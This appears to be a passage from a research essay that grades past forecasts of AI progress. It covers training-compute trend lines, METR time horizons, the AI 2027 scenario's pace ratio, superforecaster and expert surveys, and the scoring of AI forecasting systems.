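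The compute figures are also rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its figures for GPT-4.5 are hard to reconcile. One estimate is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of Grok 4's, but Epoch also expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4.

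Almost no forecasts for 2026 can be scored, because research institutes appear to have published no compute estimates for any of the year's closed frontier models. In September Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch's figure for Grok-3, from February 2025, was already 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the published record has barely moved in 19 months, whereas growth of 5x a year would have raised it thirteenfold. Either the largest runs stopped growing or developers stopped disclosing enough for outsiders to estimate them. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that is "probably Mythos 5", which would be about 60% of the trend's value for mid-2026, but this is one person's speculation. GPT-6 Astra is out, but Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5 can't be scored either.

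Company budgets suggest that AI companies have the capacity for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. But those budgets also pay for experiments and serving customers, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

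Epoch AI's researchers have also forecast limits to this growth. Part of the growth since 2020 has come from longer training runs, whose duration has risen 1.4x a year. Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027 (interval 2025 to 2029). If runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers add chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that a company can rent a small number of chips immediately, but a data center costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two or three years to build. On its trends page, Epoch AI is more optimistic, saying that the growth in training compute and its causes appear set to continue through 2030.

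### Cost, methods or policy

The growth from 2012 to 2017 was partly a one-time catch-up. OpenAI's researchers noted that most results before 2014 used one to eight graphics chips, and they credited the trend mainly to people finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. Moving from two chips to a hundred costs little, but the same fifty-fold increase on hardware that already costs millions of dollars requires a budget that few organizations had in 2018.

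At Grok 4's cost per operation, a training run on the trend line from AlphaGo Zero would have cost about $27 trillion in July 2025, close to a year's output of the US economy. On Lohn and Musser's line, it would have cost about $520 billion. Chips have lately delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year, so for compute to keep doubling every 3.4 months, spending on the largest run would have to grow nearly eightfold a year. Epoch estimates that training costs have grown 3.5x a year.

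The hardware economics that Sarma and colleagues cite in support of compute trends determine only the price of chips. The rest of the 2018 trend depended on how fast budgets would grow, and a fitted line contains no information about that. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* points to the same pressures on the largest models, which are expensive to train and run and yield diminishing returns for many abilities.

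Changes in method clearly affected training compute after 2024, when reasoning techniques gave developers a cheaper way to improve models than a larger training run. Their role in the shortfall before GPT-4 is less certain. The record for training compute passed from a Go program that learned by playing itself to language models trained on text, and Lohn and Musser describe how hard it was to split such models across thousands of chips. But nobody has measured how much of the shortfall came from engineering trouble and how much from unwillingness to pay.

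Policy explains very little of the error. When GPT-4 was released, the line from AlphaGo Zero was already off by 12.1 of its eventual 15.8 doublings, and the lower line by 6.4 of its eventual 10.1. The first broad US export controls on AI chips came only five months before that release and applied to sales to China, whereas OpenAI and xAI are American companies. The European Union places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but Epoch counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. Laboratories announced training pauses in 2026, after the test period had ended.

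Extending the 2018 line was therefore a forecast that assumed no intervention, and that assumption very nearly held, so the error can't be blamed on intervention. Training compute fell at least a thousandfold short of the trend even though policy did almost nothing to slow it. A shortfall against a trend line is therefore weak evidence for later claims that a pause or a treaty has slowed AI.

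## How well have capability trend lines done?

Forecasts that extended the 2018 compute trend came out far too high. Forecasts that extended METR's time-horizon trend came out too low.

### METR's 2025 trend, one year on

Kwa and colleagues found in March 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A hold-out test fits a curve to early data only and compares its prediction with later data. Here it can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2025 and which has a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes on METR's January 2026 re-estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. With a doubling time of 207 days,

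forecast = 60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

METR's value for Opus 4.6 is about 719 minutes, so the forecast was too low by log2(719/191), or 1.9 doublings. A four-month doubling time gives 430 minutes, which is too low by 0.7 doublings. The table adds two OpenAI models from the months in between, using the rounded values Lee reports.

| Model | METR's value (minutes) | Seven-month line | Miss (doublings) | Four-month line | Miss (doublings) |
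|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 180 | 104 | 0.8 | 153 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 360 | 158 | 1.2 | 313 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 719 | 191 | 1.9 | 430 | 0.7 |

Both lines still beat a forecast of no change, which would have missed Opus 4.6 by 3.6 doublings. Measured against that forecast, the seven-month line had a skill of 47% and the four-month line had 79%. The compute line from AlphaGo Zero had a skill of −36%.

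The test has only one starting point and one noisy end point, but even the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is well above the seven-month forecast. The four-month forecast of about 7 hours is inside the interval. The result is therefore strong evidence against the seven-month forecast and hardly any evidence against the four-month one. An error in the starting point is unlikely to explain the seven-month forecast's miss, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would have to have been 226 minutes instead of 60 for that forecast to be right. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave that model a horizon of around 50 minutes, which would make the miss slightly larger, at 2.2 doublings.

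METR's change of method matters more. The seven-month trend came from its older task suite, but METR measured Opus 4.6 on a larger one. Switching to the larger suite had shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Over 346 days, those two rates differ by about half a doubling, so roughly a quarter of the miss could come from the new tasks. Using the four-month line also relies on hindsight, since much of the evidence for a rate that fast comes from models released after February 2025.

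Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) ran a version of the test that doesn't depend on a single model at either end. Their paper, *The Customer Is the Builder*, is about whether companies will use coding agents to build software they now buy, and they wanted to know how far to trust METR's trend. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons of frontier models released before late February 2025, when Anthropic previewed its coding agent Claude Code. All eight frontier models that METR measured after that were above the line. The median model had 3.6 times the predicted horizon, a miss of 1.85 doublings.

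A trend line with too shallow a slope will fall below every later model, so finding all eight models above the line is weaker evidence than eight independent misses would be. Malo and colleagues also warn that the choice of models, changes in the task mix and measurement problems may have contributed to the result. Still, with eight models above the line, it is harder to attribute the miss to a chance result from one model. Lee raised that possibility in April, when he wrote that the apparent acceleration of recent months might be a statistical artifact.

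Deliberate intervention can't explain a miss in this direction, since it would have held the models below the line.

### Benchmark scores and the ECI

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) also published dated forecasts, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, after comparing six methods on old data. They sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Predicting benchmark scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for the best models. Predicting a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating, cut the error to 9.5 points. (The Elo ratings came from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.) The same two-step method had an error of 19.7 points when it used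 training compute instead of release date.

They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems. They predicted that the best systems would solve 87% by January 2026. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was still about the best score for a general model in January. The forecast was about 6 points too high, less than the method's typical error on old data. A no-change forecast of 62.2%, the best public result with Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they wrote, would have missed by about 19 points, so the method had a skill of about 67%.

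Pimpale and colleagues had thought their forecast might be too low, because they left out the gains from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. It came out high instead, possibly because they assumed a maximum score of 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark can keep scores from ever reaching 100%. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted a score of 54% for models run in the team's own simple software, with little effort to get the best performance out of them. Leaderboard scores can't show whether that forecast was right, because most come from more elaborate setups.

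In October 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 capability units a year to October 2028. That gives a score of about 4.4 units, which they convert to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Nobody can score that forecast yet, but the first year allows two rough checks.

The paper's forecast amounts to about 13 points a year on the public ECI (interval 10 to 15), and Epoch estimates the actual rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. The conversion uses GPT-4 and GPT-5, which score about 126 and 150 on the public ECI and 1.60 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale is worth about 23 points. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch's estimate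 is an easy test because its period overlaps with the data behind the forecast. There is little overlap for OpenAI's figure, but the company is measuring its own field with its own version of the index.

The other check uses the paper's formula for turning capability C into a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5 this gives 181 minutes, very close to the three hours Lee reports. Half a year of growth at 0.55 units a year raises C from 2.65 to 2.92 by early February 2026, and the formula then gives about 500 minutes. METR's value for Opus 4.6 was half a doubling higher. This miss is much smaller than the seven-month line's, but the forecasters had newer data and were predicting only half as far ahead.

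### How the AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI research speeding up as AI systems take over more of it. Its path is therefore steeper than a plain extension of METR's trend. The project has since compared the scenario with events and expressed the result as a pace:

pace = time the scenario took to reach today's level / time that has really passed

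Suppose an AI company's revenue takes 16 months from publication to reach the level the scenario predicted for month 12. The pace for revenue is then 12/16, or 75%. The project calculates this pace for each quantity the scenario gave numbers for and combines the results. The combined pace was about 65% in the first grading, 75% in a later one, and between 70% and 90% in the August 2026 edition.

We can calculate the same ratio for METR's trend. Going from 60 to 719 minutes takes 3.58 doublings, or 742 days at 207 days per doubling. Models took 346 days, so progress was 214% as fast as the seven-month line predicted and 126% as fast as the four-month line predicted. Over roughly the same period, progress was therefore faster than the simple trend predicted but slower than in the scenario with a built-in acceleration.

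A pace ratio is easy to understand and expresses revenue, compute and benchmark scores in the same unit, time. It can also be used to correct the rest of the forecast. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the project expects the Automated Coder, its milestone for full automation of coding, in mid-2027. At 60%, it expects the milestone in early 2028.

The 75% ratio isn't a proper score. *AI 2027* gives one path with no probabilities, so the ratio can't reward a forecaster for being honest about uncertainty. A forecaster who thought the path had a one-in-ten chance of being nearly right would get the same 75% as one who was sure of it. The ratio also has no baseline, so we can't tell whether 75% is impressive or poor without knowing what a simple trend would have achieved.

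Even as a measure of forecast error, the average pace depends on which metrics it includes. The project's range of 70% to 90% reflects different choices of metrics and ways to combine them. For August, the project dropped some older predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, and it left out the leading Chinese company's compute for lack of data. If three hypothetical metrics had paces of 50%, 75% and 100%, their average would be 75%, and removing the slowest would raise it to 87.5% without any change in actual progress. The rise from 65% to as much as 90% is therefore poor evidence that progress sped up, whether the dropped predictions would have raised or lowered the average.

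Estimates of the starting values can change too. Coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, has one of the lowest paces, partly because the project now thinks uplift was smaller in early 2025 than it believed when it wrote the scenario. The project calls public attention to AI its biggest predictive error, because the survey it had chosen as a measure shows no increase. It suspects it chose a bad survey, since AI seems to have become much more prominent. That may be right, but a forecaster who can replace a measure after seeing the result will nearly always find one that gives a better score.

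Some of the scenario's claims are qualitative. The project considers the scenario's account of early 2026, headed "Coding Automation", very close to what happened. In the scenario, China consolidates its AI companies and makes compute a high priority in mid-2026. The project acknowledges that this has apparently not happened.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), another forecaster graded 35 of its predictions by hand and judged 19 totally correct. The share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024, as one would expect with a longer horizon. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the counts are rough. The grader also thought the 2021 scenario was too cautious about AI capabilities. If so, Kokotajlo underestimated progress in 2021 and overestimated it in 2025.

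### Benchmark tasks and company work

All of these tests compare a forecast with a benchmark or another published measure. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam objects to the benchmarks themselves. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear assignments and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

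OpenAI's own figures also show a large gap. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own, with tasks grouped by how long they would take a person. The upper two rows of the table are OpenAI's estimates. The lower two come from a rough calculation that fits METR's type of success curve through those estimates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each time range.

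| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its 50% time horizon is about a work week, so at the usual ratio between 50% and 80% horizons, it should complete 80% of tasks lasting somewhere between 7 and 10 hours. But OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of tasks shorter than that.

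Naam's claim that the gap is growing rests on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. The rough calculation supports his claim at 80%, where the horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. At 50% it grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, only a little slower than METR's 131 days. The 80% figures are also less reliable, because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. So the data strongly support a gap, but how fast it is widening depends on the success rate.

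OpenAI's numbers also have weaknesses as a measure. According to an earlier report with the same title, which OpenAI published in September, an AI classifier judges whether each task succeeded, and the task's length is an estimate of how long a person would take. OpenAI didn't time people doing the work, as METR had. The analysis also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers don't pick tasks at random, either. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in what they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

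The effect could be considerable, because success varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If a tenth of all tasks shifted from that kind of coding to monitoring, overall success would rise by about five percentage points even if the model stayed the same. OpenAI's September report describes a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder and vaguer problems of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

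The forecasters' main reply is that the two sets of hours measure different things. METR defines a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer. A researcher who already knows the project would be faster, by as much as ten times according to the estimate Naam quotes. METR also expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* both foresaw a gap of this kind.

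A tenfold correction would cut the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. On METR's 131-day trend, that is a delay of about seven months, so the gap would matter much less than it first appears. But the correction may be too large. It applies in full only if OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an expert on the project would take, and OpenAI describes the length only as the time a human would take. The correction also doesn't rebut the claim that the gap is growing, because a constant factor of ten leaves the doubling time unchanged.

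METR itself made part of Naam's case in a July note on measuring how much AI speeds up AI research (METR, 2026). It observed that benchmark problems in this area are often unlike work at the frontier, and that agents may find good solutions to "textbook" or "toy" problems without being able to improve algorithms that experts have already optimized heavily.

The AI Futures Project had also moved away from time horizons before Naam's article appeared. In August it gave the most weight to coding uplift in forecasting the Automated Coder, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to full automation. This avoids Naam's objection, but uplift, unlike time horizon, is very hard to measure. The project estimates how fast uplift is growing using surveys in which Anthropic's employees judged their own speed-up, which it suspects they overestimate. METR said in July that measuring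 uplift accurately in an experiment is very difficult.

Epoch AI looked for signs of uplift in finished work instead. Its researchers studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours of work by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

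Whether a capability forecast came true can depend on whose tasks it specified. A forecast that an AI model would have a 50% time horizon of 12 hours on METR's suite by October 2026 would have resolved as yes, but a forecast that AI agents would complete half of OpenAI's 12-hour research tasks on their own by then would almost certainly have resolved as no.

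## Do human and AI forecasters beat the trend line?

People who forecast by judgment can use information that a fitted curve leaves out. This helped with training compute, where Carey, and later Lohn and Musser, expected the 2018 trend to break because of its cost, and it did. But judgment has seldom beaten a sensible trend line in forecasting capabilities, and forecasters with the best general records have mostly underestimated progress.

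### The record up to 2023

Metaculus scored forecasts on the AI questions that had resolved on its platform by 2023. It compared its community's median forecast with its own aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good forecasting records and pushes the result away from 50%.

| | Community | Metaculus' aggregate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
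| CRPS, 88 numerical questions | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The community's skill was 17% on the yes-or-no questions and 44% on the numerical ones. But skill was measured against baselines that ignore past trends, so these figures don't show whether the community would have beaten a trend line. The questions covered funding, legislation and export bans as well as capabilities.

Open Philanthropy looked at 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. The average log score was 0.70, on a scale where a flat distribution gets zero, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than a flat distribution. Errors in opposite directions canceled out, so there was no overall bias. Forecasters underestimated benchmark performance, overestimated computing hardware and the number of AI papers, and may have slightly overestimated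 the economic indicators. When they were too optimistic, the outcome fell below their 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

Machine-learning researchers did fairly well in a 2016 survey in which the research group AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible after five and a half years, while the researchers' answers implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19. It would have been worse, at 0.26 or 0.27, if all their predicted times had been multiplied or divided by 1.5.

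A forecaster who said that none of the tasks would become feasible would have scored 0.31. One who knew that ten would, but not which ten, would have scored 0.21. So the researchers got the overall pace about right but had only a modest idea of which tasks would become feasible first. Text generation and coding advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Levermore rounded their probabilities down, which made them somewhat less accurate, and he thought the true count of feasible tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

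### Superforecasters and AI insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared people with a trend line, using its 2022 tournament of 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records on mostly geopolitical questions). It published the first results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it didn't beat the trend either.

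That result covers energy, weapons and disease as well as AI, and many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. But for the four AI outcomes, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave it 24.6%. Three of the outcomes were scores on language-model benchmarks. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the gold medal a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

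Forecasters closer to the field did better in a survey for 2025. AI Digest recruited 421 people for the survey through its newsletter and X. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table uses the figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and adds a skill score measured against a forecast of no change. The starting values include any records that OpenAI's o3 set shortly before the survey closed.

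| | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 23% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |

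These results are the best evidence against the claim that everyone always underestimates AI, because two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact and one was too high. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey's median forecast was 88% and Pimpale and colleagues' statistical method predicted 87%, so the human and trend forecasts had nearly the same error.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where Epoch AI found that some respondents had ignored the existing trend and reasoned from how hard the test looked. For revenue, many respondents did extend the trend, assuming growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Respondents also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings, giving 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so these forecasts had a Brier score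 of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median forecasts as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

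A trend line would have given a higher forecast. There were 255 days from the start of the survey to the end of the year, and if 80% horizons grow as fast as 50% horizons, METR's 131-day doubling time gives

1.5 × 2^(255/131) = 5.8 hours

With the older doubling time of 207 days, the result is 3.5 hours. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were close to this seven-month trend, although models had been improving faster than that for a year. Even 5.8 hours may be too low, given the 7 to 10 hours implied for GPT-6 Astra, though that figure comes from a different task suite.

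The panel also expected growth to slow sharply. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so taking three or four years implies a doubling time of at least two and a half years. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark in 2028. If the 131-day trend continued from Mythos Preview's value in May, a model would reach eight hours in November 2026.

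These comparisons slightly favor the trend line, because it assumes no intervention, while the panelists were forecasting what would really happen. But a small chance of intervention hardly changes a median. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 5.8-hour trend, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and adds a 10% chance that progress stops at once. Her median falls by 0.14 doublings, to about 5.2 hours. To lower her median to 3.4 hours, she would need to put the chance of a halt at about 36%.

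### The Millennium Prize question

In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, according to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for each. On 8 September, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which proves that under the standard equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

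Alexander counts the 5% as a failed forecast, but he doesn't give the question's exact wording, which the score depends on. If the question required only a correct proof by an AI, the answer is very probably yes. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), treats the matter as settled. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) uses the more careful phrase "may finally have been resolved".

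If the question required official recognition, the answer for 2026 must be no. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* explains that the Clay Institute considers a proof only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. A 5% forecast has a Brier score of 0.90 if the answer is yes and 0.0025 if no.

People could also dispute how much the AI did by itself. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising, and used OpenAI's coding agent to pass useful ideas between groups. The European Mathematical Society notes that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. In June 2026, the median forecast on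 the Metaculus question was December 2035, based on only 17 forecasters.

The 5% looks like a base rate. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 26 years, or about 4% a year. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That equals a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. A constant chance makes sense for a process that doesn't change, but AI's chance of solving a problem it probably can't solve this year should rise each year as models improve.

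### One long surprise or a bad habit?

According to Alexander, forecasting experts disagree about what these misses mean. Some see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and because AI capabilities tend to rise together, the misses from 2022 to 2026 may amount to one big miss. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes were as closely tied together as those probabilities allow, the chance would be 2.3%, which is still a bad miss but one that a careful forecaster could have.

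Others think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which works when the near future resembles the past. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that people who practice on short-term questions may learn that things change more slowly than expected, without noticing where that rule stops working. He also suspects that the truth about AI is often not among the hypotheses forecasters consider.

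Forecasters can instead rely on a big idea, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its compute, data and size. But Sempere also cites a review of past futurists, which found that people who applied a few big ideas to everything generally did badly, even when the ideas were right.

Comparing superforecasters with experts gives some support to the habit explanation, since a surprising run of AI progress should surprise both groups. Superforecasters were further off than experts on all four AI outcomes in the tournament, but they were closer on climate technology. They predicted that green hydrogen would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both differences arose because superforecasters expected less change than experts. The two groups' overall accuracy was nearly the same.

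The order of the forecasts also matters, because a good forecaster updates after an unlucky miss, and her next forecast should be as likely to be too high as too low. By April 2026 the panel had seen a year of time horizons above the seven-month trend, yet its medians still matched that trend, so its misses look more like habit than bad luck.

But people who follow AI closely and don't rely on base rates were also repeatedly surprised. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were well above its author's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. The seven-month line was also too low over that period, by 1.9 doublings, so at least part of the underestimation came from a real acceleration.

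A better test would choose a group of people and a trend line in advance and compare their forecasts on the same questions every year. If both sets of forecasts are too low, progress was surprisingly fast that year, but if only the people's are, their method is the likely cause. The same people should also forecast other fast-growing quantities, such as battery sales, to show whether they underestimate AI in particular or exponential growth in general.

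A test of forecasters should count years rather than questions, because questions about the same year are closely correlated. A calibrated forecaster's median would be too low four years in a row about 6% of the time, compared with 41% for a forecaster whose habits make her too low in four years out of five. Four such years would therefore favor the habit explanation by roughly seven to one. A pause by the main laboratories would invalidate the test, since it could make low forecasts accurate even if the habit remained.

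### Forecasting a bend in the curve

Judgment may be most useful on questions that a straight line can't address, such as whether automated AI research will speed up progress. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute put this question to eight experts and ten superforecasters in a pilot study, which METR described in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They asked participants for the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times as fast.

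Effective compute combines hardware and algorithms. It measures how much more compute the old algorithms would have needed to match a new model. If a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The researchers then asked both groups to give the probability again, assuming that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%, so most of the disagreement was about whether AI would become that capable. A superhuman score on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed few minds, because many participants already expected one by 2027.

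Superforecasters and experts still disagreed widely about the consequences. For events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% and the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

These medians could easily shift, because they come from only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Nobody can score the main question yet. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is less than threefold, but that estimate covers one company and uses a different measure.

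### AI systems as forecasters of AI

AI systems have become good forecasters, though how good is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, its benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. It also said in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that AI entrants can look up live market prices instead of doing their own analysis.

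People still beat AI in live forecasting contests, though sometimes narrowly. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that professional forecasters outperformed the bots between January and April. In a separate Metaculus contest of about fifty questions, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

These contests are weak evidence about forecasting AI progress. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which about half concern security and defense and only 4% concern science and technology of any kind. Alexander reports that AI forecasters, like people, have underestimated AI progress. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told him that instructing an AI to adopt a fast-progress view doesn't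 help, because the AI raises every estimate without working out what the view implies.

A backtest, in which an AI forecasts events that have already happened using only earlier information, would be a quick way to get more evidence. Paleka and colleagues show that such tests can easily reveal the answers. Suppose someone in late 2026 tests an AI on an old question about whether a machine will solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The question can be settled this early only if the answer is yes, so an AI that knows the date of the test can answer correctly without any forecasting skill. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had this flaw, and at least 10% in another.

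Searching only for old documents doesn't solve the problem either. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 still prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous later. Training cutoffs are also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when researchers told it the cutoff was November, it described a meeting held that month. It may have guessed from earlier reports.

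An AI can also copy human forecasts. Bettors on the site Manifold had been discussing since May 2023 whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that has read their odds may match human accuracy without any independent skill. It may also repeat human errors, so when people and AI systems both forecast 5%, both forecasts may rest on the same mistake.

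Correlated questions make it risky to pick the best forecaster from past scores. An AI that treats fast progress as certain will outscore a better, more cautious forecaster in every fast year, then fail badly in a slow one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and measuring how much a system improves on the human crowd's forecast.

Alexander also asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He doesn't trust either figure, because he thinks these systems don't handle such questions well and because AI experts have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters. He admits that his own movement has put its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

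## Why do long-range projections move so much?

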